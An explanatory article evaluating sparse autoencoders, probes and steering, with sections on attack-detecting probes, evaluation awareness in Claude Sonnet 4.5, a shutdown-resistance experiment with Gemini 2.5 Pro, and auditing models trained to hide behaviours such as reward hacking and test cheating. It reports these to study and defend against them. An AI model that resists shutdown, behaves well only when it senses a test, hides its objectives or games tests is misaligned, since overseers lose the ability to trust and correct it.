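Averaging scores over a long prompt hides a short attack. Suppose each harmless token scores −1 and each token of an attack scores 10. A 100-token attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens raises the average from −1 to about −0.999, a rise too small for any threshold to catch. The new probe instead takes the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify each prompt. When the team passed the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

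Anthropic has built a similar system against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service, the system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break it. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

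Besides needing little compute, the probe complemented the external classifiers. Its scores agreed less with theirs than theirs did with one another, and averaging its scores with a small classifier's stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. The imaginary auditor gained in the same way from combining a feature with a questionnaire.

### Predicting where a latent is active

Testing a description takes two steps, and language models usually do both. One model receives texts on which the latent was strongly, moderately and not at all active, and writes a description such as "mentions of living rooms". A second model uses the description to estimate how active the latent will be on each of a set of new texts. Smith and colleagues scored the description by the rank correlation between the estimates and the real activity, which is 1 if the model ranks the texts perfectly and about 0 if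 it guesses.

The choice of texts affects the result. Peng and colleagues note that a vague description may be enough to tell a latent's strongest examples from random text, while a very specific one may miss the moderate examples. Other researchers reverse the procedure by having a model write new text that fits the description, then checking whether the latent becomes active. This doesn't settle how specific a description should be either, and researchers haven't agreed on a method.

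Averaging the scores over a whole dictionary can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagined an SAE in which most latents respond to particular pairs of words and a small group accounts for all the meaningful reconstruction. Suppose that 96,000 word-pair latents score 0.9 and are each active on one token in 100,000, while 4,000 unreadable latents score 0.1 and are each active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.87. But a typical token activates about one word-pair latent and 2,000 unreadable ones, so an average weighted by how often each latent is active is only 0.10. The weighted average is the relevant one for someone who wants to interpret the latents active on an ordinary sentence.

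For a single latent, as in the test based on Peirce's maxim, the most informative texts are those for which the description and a rival description make different predictions. For example, we can't use English text to distinguish "mentions of living rooms" from "the English phrase 'living room'", but we can use French text that mentions living rooms.

Even a perfect score would show only that the description predicts the latent, not that anyone can predict what the network will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues add that the score doesn't establish what role the latent plays in the network, and descriptions can score well even on networks with random weights.

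### Information that the network may not use

A feature can also detect a property perfectly without affecting the model's output. Suppose that a layer's activations are $h = s\,w_1 + c\,w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $s$ represents the topic of a statement, and $c$ indicates whether the statement is false. Suppose also that the later layers respond only to $w_1 \cdot h$, which equals $s$. A probe along $w_2$ computes $w_2 \cdot h = c$ and so detects falsehood perfectly, but setting $c$ to zero would not change the output.

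The probe's direction and the behaviour may also share a cause. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, activations at some layer accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might represent something else about the request that affects both the activations and the refusal. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that the model computes refusal at the layer where it can be decoded.

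Whether the network uses the direction may not matter to a company that only wants to flag attacks, because a probe can detect them well either way, but it matters to anyone who hopes to correct the behaviour by changing what the probe measures. *Detection Without Correction* reports an attempt at such a correction. The probes detected hallucinations, but steering did not correct them in any of the seven models tested.

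## Testing whether a feature steers and debugs

A direction can detect something well and still be useless for changing it, so researchers have to test separately whether it can control the model's behaviour. They steer with the direction and check whether the behaviour changes as intended and whether anything else changes.

### How to run a steering test

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one average from another. Researchers collect the activations $H^+$ from texts that express a concept and $H^-$ from texts that don't, and compute

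$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

The vector $w$ is a difference of means or, with an SAE, a latent's decoder column. In both cases, researchers can add $\alpha w$ to the activations at every token.

Some researchers prefer to clamp an SAE latent, which means holding its activity at a fixed value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the activations, replace the latent's activity $z_f$ with $\alpha$, decode, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

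$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the latent's decoder direction. So clamping is ordinary steering with a push that varies from token to token. If researchers left out the step of adding the error back, the model would also have to run on an imperfect copy of its own activations, and they might mistake the resulting damage for an effect of the latent.

The strength $\alpha$ matters as much as the direction. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, steered with a latent for hair. A low strength had no effect, a moderate one produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and a high one produced the word "hair" over and over. A test at a single strength could make this latent look useless. Researchers should try a range of strengths, choose the best on one set of prompts and report the result on another, because the best of many strengths will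 look good partly by luck. They should also tune the strength separately for each baseline, since a strength that suits one direction may be far too high for another.

The comparison has to include side effects. Suppose a customer-service model makes 20 false statements in 100 answers. Subtracting direction A leaves 8 false statements and makes 5 answers unreadable, while subtracting direction B leaves 6 and makes 30 unreadable. B's count may be lower only because fewer readable answers remain. A fairer test would subtract less of B, so that it also makes only 5 answers unreadable, and then count the false statements again.

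The choice of baseline depends on the claim. Comparing steering with prompting shows whether steering is worth using at all, and comparing it with a difference-of-means vector shows whether the SAE was needed. Random directions and unrelated latents of the same length test whether the result depended on what the direction supposedly represents, as Chang's reliance test requires.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on steering and detection. It tested two layers in each of two chat versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on 500 concepts. The concepts came from published labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly stood for it. Methods that needed labelled examples got 144 short texts per concept.

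To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept, such as a request for advice, and generated replies at 14 strengths. They chose the strength on five of the instructions and scored the replies to the other five. A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), whether it followed the instruction ($i$) and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

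$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so a fluent reply about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question scores zero.

The averages over both models were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
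| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest steering score above zero is 1, which a reply gets when all three ratings are 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the replies scored zero. The same arithmetic gives at least 76% for difference of means. Prompting scored much higher, averaging about 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, and its lead grew with model size.

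The table also shows how little detection has to do with steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector and one of the worst at steering. Choosing the SAE latent with labelled examples, instead of trusting its label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. (The detection task was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the activations, scored 0.914.)

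All the steering methods had side effects. Stronger steering made the replies follow the instruction less well. In later layers, the concept became more prominent as the strength rose, but in earlier layers it became more prominent only up to a point and then became less so.

Wu and colleagues say that the SAEs' poor scores partly reflect poor labels. An automatic process wrote the labels, and it tended to describe latents in terms of single words and miss more abstract concepts. If a latent's label is wrong, steering with it will fail on this benchmark even if the latent steers well toward something else. Prompting also had an advantage, because the models' developers had trained them to follow prompts. This advantage matters when measuring how much an SAE has learned, but not when choosing a tool, because anyone who uses a prompt benefits from that training.

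### Choosing latents that affect the output

Arad and colleagues thought researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. People usually choose a latent by reading the texts that activate it, but some latents mainly register what the model has read, while others mainly affect what it writes next. One latent in an early layer of Gemma was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if it were continuing from "primary". The latent's label was correct in a sense, but the latent was no use for making the model write about primary things.

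They therefore gave each latent an output score. They worked out which 20 tokens its direction should promote, amplified the latent while the model read the neutral words "In my experience,", and measured how likely the most favoured of those tokens became. High output scores were common in the last third of the layers and rare in the first half. Few latents scored highly on both detecting input and driving output.

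Dropping latents with low output scores raised the AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of the larger Gemma, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. The first score is close to LoRA's but only about half of prompting's. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement over AxBench as two- to threefold, but their SAEs scored well above AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140 even without the filter, so some of the improvement must have come from other differences in procedure. The comparison also seems to favour SAEs because dropping a latent removes its concept from their average, while the scores for the other methods cover all 500 concepts.

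Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag them with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents active on posts with a given tag. For each forum they kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents did about as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. They were surprised that filtering by output score made only a modest difference, since a latent that is active when a topic appears in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

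Both results show that some SAE latents steer well, which AxBench's averages had obscured. But keeping only the best latents is a different test from AxBench's, because the concept someone needs may not be among them. A working baseball latent doesn't help someone who wants to make a model more honest if no honesty latent passes the filter. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that taking only the latents with the highest statistical scores works poorly, since an SAE often splits a concept among several latents and including the related ones can improve steering.

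The scoring is also open to some doubt. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the language model gave some replies a concept rating of zero even though they were clearly on the right topic. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than the model, but there was no clear bias toward any method. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the absolute scores. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled" damage to the model and think it is more useful for research than in products.

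### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Prompting is harder to use for stopping a model from recognizing a test, since telling the model that a scenario is real might make it more suspicious. Anthropic faced this problem before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. During training, the model had become more likely to say that it was being tested, and models rarely do anything harmful when they say this. A good result on a safety test might therefore depend on the model noticing the test.

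Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report released with the model, describes how researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and looked for latents that were more active on the safety tests in the final model than in an early version. Several of the ten largest increases were in latents for fake or fictional content. They then assembled 14 directions that might support evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

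The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model said in over 80% of them that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none. Subtracting any of the directions made it mention testing less often. Subtracting some also led to misbehaviour, in 8–9% of cases for the most effective direction and 0–5% for most of the others.

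The 8% in the common summary "a rise from 0% to 8%" is the highest of many results, so it probably overstates the typical effect. The original rate could also have been above zero despite the result of 0 out of 100, because a model that misbehaved in 3% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of 100. The directions that produced one or two cases are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

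The controls make the larger effects convincing. Anthropic also subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE latents, scaled to the same length as the ones it was testing. Subtracting the random latents reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour. If the researchers ran each on all 100 scenarios, there were no cases in 1,000 runs, so the misbehaviour Anthropic found elsewhere is very unlikely to come from the size of the disturbance alone. Random latents are also a more demanding control than random directions, which may barely affect anything the model uses. The control is less exact for the four prompt-pair vectors, because Anthropic didn't scale those to a standard length.

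The effect varied widely between scenarios. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model always mentioned testing, and steering raised misbehaviour from zero to at most a few cases. On a set about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. In longer conversations, where another model played the user and tried to provoke bad behaviour, the strongest directions had clearly larger effects than random latents. In most of the additional misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing aims of its own. Even with steering, the final model did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the main scenarios.

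The experiment is weakest in its handling of side effects. The researchers adjusted the steering strength informally to get the largest visible effect without badly damaging the model, and they excluded garbled transcripts. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the written deliberation that usually comes first. Anthropic concedes that steering may simply have made the model reason less well.

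A direction might also mix awareness of tests with something that restrains bad behaviour. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the latents' labels refer to ethics. That reason is weaker for the "fake or suspicious content" latent, which promotes the word "fraud". Subtracting it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing as well as to tests. One transcript counts against this explanation, because the steered model trained a system on forbidden user data while writing that doing so violated the rules. A better check would be to subtract the latent and ask the model to identify fraud in ordinary documents.

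The SAE latents had no clear advantage over the prompt pairs. In the longer conversations, the two directions that increased several kinds of misbehaviour were the "fake or suspicious content" latent and the vector for fictional versus real scenarios. The vector could be made from two sentences, while finding the latent required a trained SAE. Whichever kind of direction is better, the experiment was useful because it showed that the model's perfect score depended partly on something that might be absent outside a test. The 8% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

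### Debugging by reading the model's reasoning

Debugging begins with a failure whose cause nobody knows. In the shutdown case, where Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have turned it off, the failure looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the full results. The researchers counted a run as compliance only if the model immediately requested the next maths problem, which would trigger the shutdown before it could submit its answers. They ran each version 1,000 times:

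| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions tell the model to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The instructions give shutdown priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The count was strict enough that many of the failures in the first version were attempts to submit the answers early or save them. In the second, whenever the model failed to comply, it mentioned in its written reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least avoid losing its work. That reasoning prompted the clearer instruction, which also eliminated resistance in two OpenAI models over 500 runs each. The last two versions tested the explanation that the model resisted in order to finish its work. In one, the model faced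 replacement, which a model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted. In the other, the model had already finished, so it should have had no reason to resist if finishing was all it wanted.

Google DeepMind didn't claim to have ruled out a mild preference for survival. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well in the same environment. In 89% of the failures in the second version, the model's reasoning also included some speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

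One commenter objected that calling the instructions ambiguous missed the point, because the model had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish and had merely given more weight to an explicit order. People worry about this kind of reasoning, the commenter argued, and nobody can write an order for every situation where it might arise. Another commenter answered that wanting to finish one particular task is different from a general drive to survive, and that the experiment gave no evidence of such a drive. Both can be right. Changing the prompt fixed this failure and revealed its immediate cause, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in a situation its instructions don't cover.

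Fixing this failure did not require a self-preservation latent, but one might have helped answer that larger question, for example by predicting which new situations lead to resistance.

### Looking for behaviour that a model hides

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't help if the model conceals the cause. Blinded auditing games test that situation. In the best-known one, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in how they are calculated. The result showed that such a discovery is possible, but four teams were too few to establish which tools were most useful, and the same people can't replay the game once they know the answer.

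Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat the game as often as they liked. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and not to confess to it. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

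With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools didn't use the model's internals. One had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format, and this raised success to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the target toward honesty reduced success to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time. A test that only counted confessions could easily miss this side effect.

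SAEs did help in one case, where the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the SAE, it saw latents for AI governance and for criticism of government, asked about policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. However, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools.

In another case, the investigator failed to use a good clue from the SAE. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The SAE tool showed a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. A more capable investigator might do better, just as Guo and colleagues' ideal auditor could extract more from SAE latents than the actual one did.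 The tool also showed only latents active on 50 generic prompts, some of which may not have involved the hidden behaviour.

Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. When they had used documents describing the behaviour and the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, tools that use the models' internals raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger kind, the tools made the investigator slightly less successful. Nobody knows which kind of training most resembles how a real model might acquire a hidden aim, so a tool that works on only one kind deserves limited trust.

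### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the mixed record of SAEs. In detection and steering, a researcher starts with a concept, such as sycophancy, and has many other ways to act on it. SAEs are at a disadvantage in detection because their reconstructions can't contain more information than the original activations, and in steering because developers have trained models to respond to prompts. In discovery, the researcher doesn't have a concept yet and wants a list of candidates, which probes and prompts can't easily supply.

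A latent's errors also do less harm when it is used for discovery. If a latent misses half of the relevant texts, a detector built on it will miss them too. But a researcher who uses the latent only as a source of ideas can test the idea by other means and discard it if it is wrong.

Their best example comes from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Using a method closely related to SAEs, the researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, which they confirmed by intervening on the model. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in a poem.

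AxBench supports the argument well because every concept was known in advance and SAEs still performed poorly. Arad and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen improved SAEs' results, which weakens that support a little, but prompting still performs better.

The Sonnet 4.5 case only partly fits this distinction. Comparing two versions of the model with an SAE was discovery, and it turned up latents for fake and fictional content that nobody had specified. But the researchers already had reason to suspect evaluation awareness, because the model kept mentioning it. They then steered with the same latents, and at least one worked as well as the best prompt pair. So the distinction applies better to the steps of a project than to whole projects.

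AuditBench is the most serious difficulty, because finding a hidden behaviour is discovery by any definition and SAEs hardly helped. The cause in the shutdown case was also unknown, and reading the model's reasoning was enough to find it. Peng and colleagues may be right that SAEs are better at discovery than at acting on known concepts, but that wouldn't make them better at discovery than other methods. Anyone who wants to use an SAE for discovery should compare it with those methods too, including asking a language model to propose candidates.

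SAEs also have newer competitors that use the activations, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. One copy of a model learns to describe activations in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Anthropic reports in its Transformer Circuits Thread that the descriptions became more informative during training, although training did not directly reward accuracy or readability.

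Anthropic nevertheless continued to use SAEs in 2026, using latents for known concepts to look for unknown problems. *Section 4b* of an online digest of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that researchers picked out latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. An automated system sampled transcripts from the model's training, flagged those in which these latents were active at the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. Another part of the digest, *White-Box Interpretability*, gives an example in which the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words like "dishonest".

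This system uses known concepts to find unknown episodes. It can tolerate more false alarms than an automatic alarm can, because each one leads only to some further checking. But a threshold set at a percentile of the same transcripts will flag some of them even if the model has done nothing wrong, so a flag is weak evidence of misbehaviour until someone has read the transcript. The obvious baseline is a language model that reads the same transcripts and looks for misbehaviour, and the latents are worth having if they find episodes that it misses.

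## Checking whether the benchmark measures usefulness at all

The evidence that a feature is useful usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A feature can do well on a benchmark without being useful, because the score may be mostly noise or measure something nobody needs. Researchers can check for both problems before trusting a score. In 2026 some researchers checked the standard benchmarks for SAEs, and several of the benchmarks did badly.

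### How convenience sets the standard

Success on a good proxy task would be evidence of progress toward a real goal. Researchers often choose a benchmark for other reasons, for example because the labels already exist. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes six tests from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Two of them use only two datasets each, including a collection of short biographies labeled with each person's profession. Hardly anyone needs an SAE to recognize professions. Confirmed examples of strategic lying would be far more valuable, but researchers lack them, so they mostly test lie detectors on lies they instructed a model to tell.

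Cost is one reason few teams run experiments with people. Chanin spent about $30 on a commercial language model to score the descriptions of latents from four SAEs, five times each. An experiment in which people used those latents to make real decisions would cost far more.

The most misleading choice is the one a team makes after seeing the results. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and a team compares them on ten independent benchmarks. On each, the new method has a 5% chance of winning by luck. The chance of at least one win is

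$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If the team reports only the benchmark it won on, readers will think the chance of a lucky result was 5% when it was 40%. The problem can arise within a single benchmark, because SAEBench reports some of its tests at seven settings each. Chanin's audit covered 34 scores. If they were independent, a useless method would win on at least one of them 83% of the time. The scores overlap, so the true figure is lower, but readers can't work it out without knowing what the team tried.

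The team can avoid this by naming one benchmark and one setting in advance. It can also demand stronger evidence from each test. If the chance of winning by luck were only 0.5% on each of the ten benchmarks, the chance of at least one lucky win would be back to about 5%. Or the team can repeat the winning comparison on new data. None of these steps prevents a team from picking a task that suits its method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards, acknowledges that its proposals don't prevent this either. It recommends that researchers state the choice openly, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

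### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. The DeepMind team's imaginary lie detector, which responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now", is an example of how this could happen.

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, 90 of which come with such an admission. The detector of admissions catches 90, while a rival that catches 70% of lies of every kind catches 70. A team that keeps whichever version scores higher will therefore keep the detector of admissions, even if nobody cheats. If the team then uses it on a model that writes admissions in only 10 of every 100 lies, it will catch those 10, while the rival would still have caught 70.

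A lucky win usually disappears on new data, but this problem will remain if the new data come from the same source. About 90 of the next 100 lies will contain admissions, and the wrong detector will win again, so the team has to collect lies of a different kind. Training a model against the detector would make matters worse, because the model could set off fewer alarms by leaving out the admissions while lying as often as before.

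The people who design SAEs run a similar risk. As Chanin points out, they make progress by comparing small changes, such as one sparsity penalty against another, and building later designs on the winner. If the benchmark is noisy, much of this work is wasted. If it measures the wrong thing, each round of changes can make SAEs less useful.

### An audit of SAEBench

Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, published the audit in May 2026. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the scores against, so Chanin looked for signs of a bad test. A good test should give about the same score when repeated on the same SAE. Its scores should rise as an SAE trains, and in an artificial network with known features, they should be higher for SAEs that recover those features better.

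Two of the tests did especially badly, and both work by removing latents:

- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) starts with a probe for each of four categories, such as four professions. Researchers find the latents whose removal most damages one probe, set them to zero, and measure how much more accuracy that probe loses than the other three do. A score of 0.094 means 9.4 percentage points more.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned a bias. For example, researchers train it to recognize a profession on biographies in which everyone with that profession is a man. They then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

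Researchers can run either test with anything from 2 to 500 latents removed, and 10 is the standard number.

**Repeat runs.** Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The SAE was the same every time, so any variation in the scores was noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a score across runs, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin multiplied by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 to get the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level:

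$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Some of the results were:

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
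| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Suppose a team tests two SAEs once each on TPP with 50 latents removed, and they score 0.094 and 0.150. The second score is 60% higher, but the team still has no good evidence that the SAEs differ, because the difference in scores is 0.056 and it would need to be 0.083.

The team could run the test three times on each SAE and compare the averages. By Chanin's formula, a difference of about 0.048 would then be reliable. (The paper's text gives a smaller multiplier, which would put the threshold at 0.034, but that doesn't follow from the formula.) The noise also depends on the SAE, so a careful team would measure it on its own SAEs. On one GPT-2 SAE, the same test had a standard deviation of only 0.006, so a difference of 0.024 would have been reliable even with single runs.

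Even a reliable difference on this test might not favour the better SAE, because the SAE with the higher score might simply have had less training. Chanin trained four SAEs, of two designs and two levels of sparsity, on 1.5 billion tokens each, and tested them at 28 points during training. The TPP score fell during training for all four with 50 or more latents removed, but rose with 10 or fewer removed. SCR also fell for all four with 50 or more latents removed, and for two of them at the standard setting of 10. In one SAE, TPP with 50 latents removed fell by 0.048 per billion tokens, which is nearly the gap between 0.094 and 0.150.

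Chanin treats a falling score as a sign of a bad test. This is reasonable, since reconstruction, probing and the description scores all improved over the same period. But the test may still be sound, because more training could make an SAE better at rebuilding activations and worse at keeping concepts apart, for example through absorption.

People who design SAEs usually compare versions that differ in one setting. Chanin trained four such versions, each from three random seeds, and measured how much of the variation in each score came from the setting and how much came from the seed or when the test was run. A score passed if the setting accounted for more than 20% of the variation, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Only 7 of the 34 scores passed.

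Four of those seven measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations or how many of its latents are ever active, and neither is a use that anyone has for an SAE. The other three are two versions of the 113-dataset probe test and one score from RAVEL, a test of editing facts. In RAVEL, researchers try, for example, to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. When the SAEs were very different, the tests ranked them broadly alike, with an average correlation of 0.44 between rankings. For the similar SAEs, the average was 0.08, so the rankings were almost unrelated.

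If a score fails to separate four similar SAEs, they might be equally good at whatever it measures, so the score isn't necessarily bad. But a designer still can't use it to choose between them.

Chanin's third test uses an artificial network that produces activations from 16,384 known feature directions. Some features can be present only if others are; for example, "poodle" requires "dog". Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. He also built a perfect dictionary from true directions.

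The perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. TPP's correlation with true quality was −0.03 at its standard setting. It rose to 0.60 with 500 latents removed, but TPP then had a correlation of −0.49 with another measure of quality, whether latents are active at the right times. Probing with 16 latents did better, with correlations of 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of features. But the single-feature test was too easy to pick out the best SAE, though it could identify a bad one. Almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on it, even though their directions matched the true ones to very different degrees.

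These correlations depend on how the artificial network works. Across three altered versions of the network, SCR's correlation at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although Chanin trained only five SAEs on each. Researchers also can't use the artificial network to test descriptions or edited facts, because it contains no language.

Chanin recommends that people stop using TPP and SCR, and found the 113-dataset probe test, which Kantamneni and colleagues designed to compare SAEs with ordinary probes, the most reliable of the tests that measure more than reconstruction. Its scores barely changed between runs, rose during training, and clearly separated the four very different SAEs. Chanin attributes this reliability to the large number of datasets and to cross-validation, in which researchers tune the probe on held-out parts of the training data. The test was less reliable at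 ranking the similar SAEs. When the probe could use 16 latents, a different SAE scored highest with each of the three training seeds.

**Broken SAEs.** The probe test also has a blind spot, which Chanin found by damaging an SAE on purpose. He shuffled the decoder, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. He also built an SAE with random weights and about the usual number of active latents:

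| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling would ruin the SAE for steering, because anyone who amplified the "French" latent would be adding some other latent's direction. The probe test and the descriptions didn't reveal the damage, since they depend only on when a latent is active. They can support using a latent as a detector, but not using it to change behaviour. The tests that change activations, even SCR, did reveal the damage, though the fall in TPP is less clear because the intact SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029. SCR may therefore be good enough to catch a badly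 broken SAE, though it is a poor way to choose between two working ones.

### Random networks

The SAE with random weights is a control, which means researchers run the same test on it knowing that it lacks what the test is supposed to find. If it still scores high, a high score can't be evidence of that thing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by luck, like the one lucky benchmark in ten.

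For a neural network, the equivalent of the salmon is a network of the same design with random weights. The paper proposes repeating an analysis on $B$ such networks and computing

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, if none does as well as the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The researchers tried this with 100 random versions of BERT. Probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers of the trained BERT were distinguishable from those on the random networks.

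The other layers still contain information about parts of speech. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so the input already carries this information, and enough of it survives random layers for a probe to find. The control measures what the trained network adds. In a third experiment, the researchers used Pythia 160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe on the input to the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. After all the layers, with their weights randomized, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. The network seems to learn some geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

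The control matters for some uses and not for others. Someone who only wants to sort film reviews can use a probe whether or not a random network would do just as well. If it would, they don't need a trained network, and a simple word count is probably worth trying. But someone who wants to predict or change what the trained network does needs to know about its own processing, and information that merely passes through from the input doesn't help with that.

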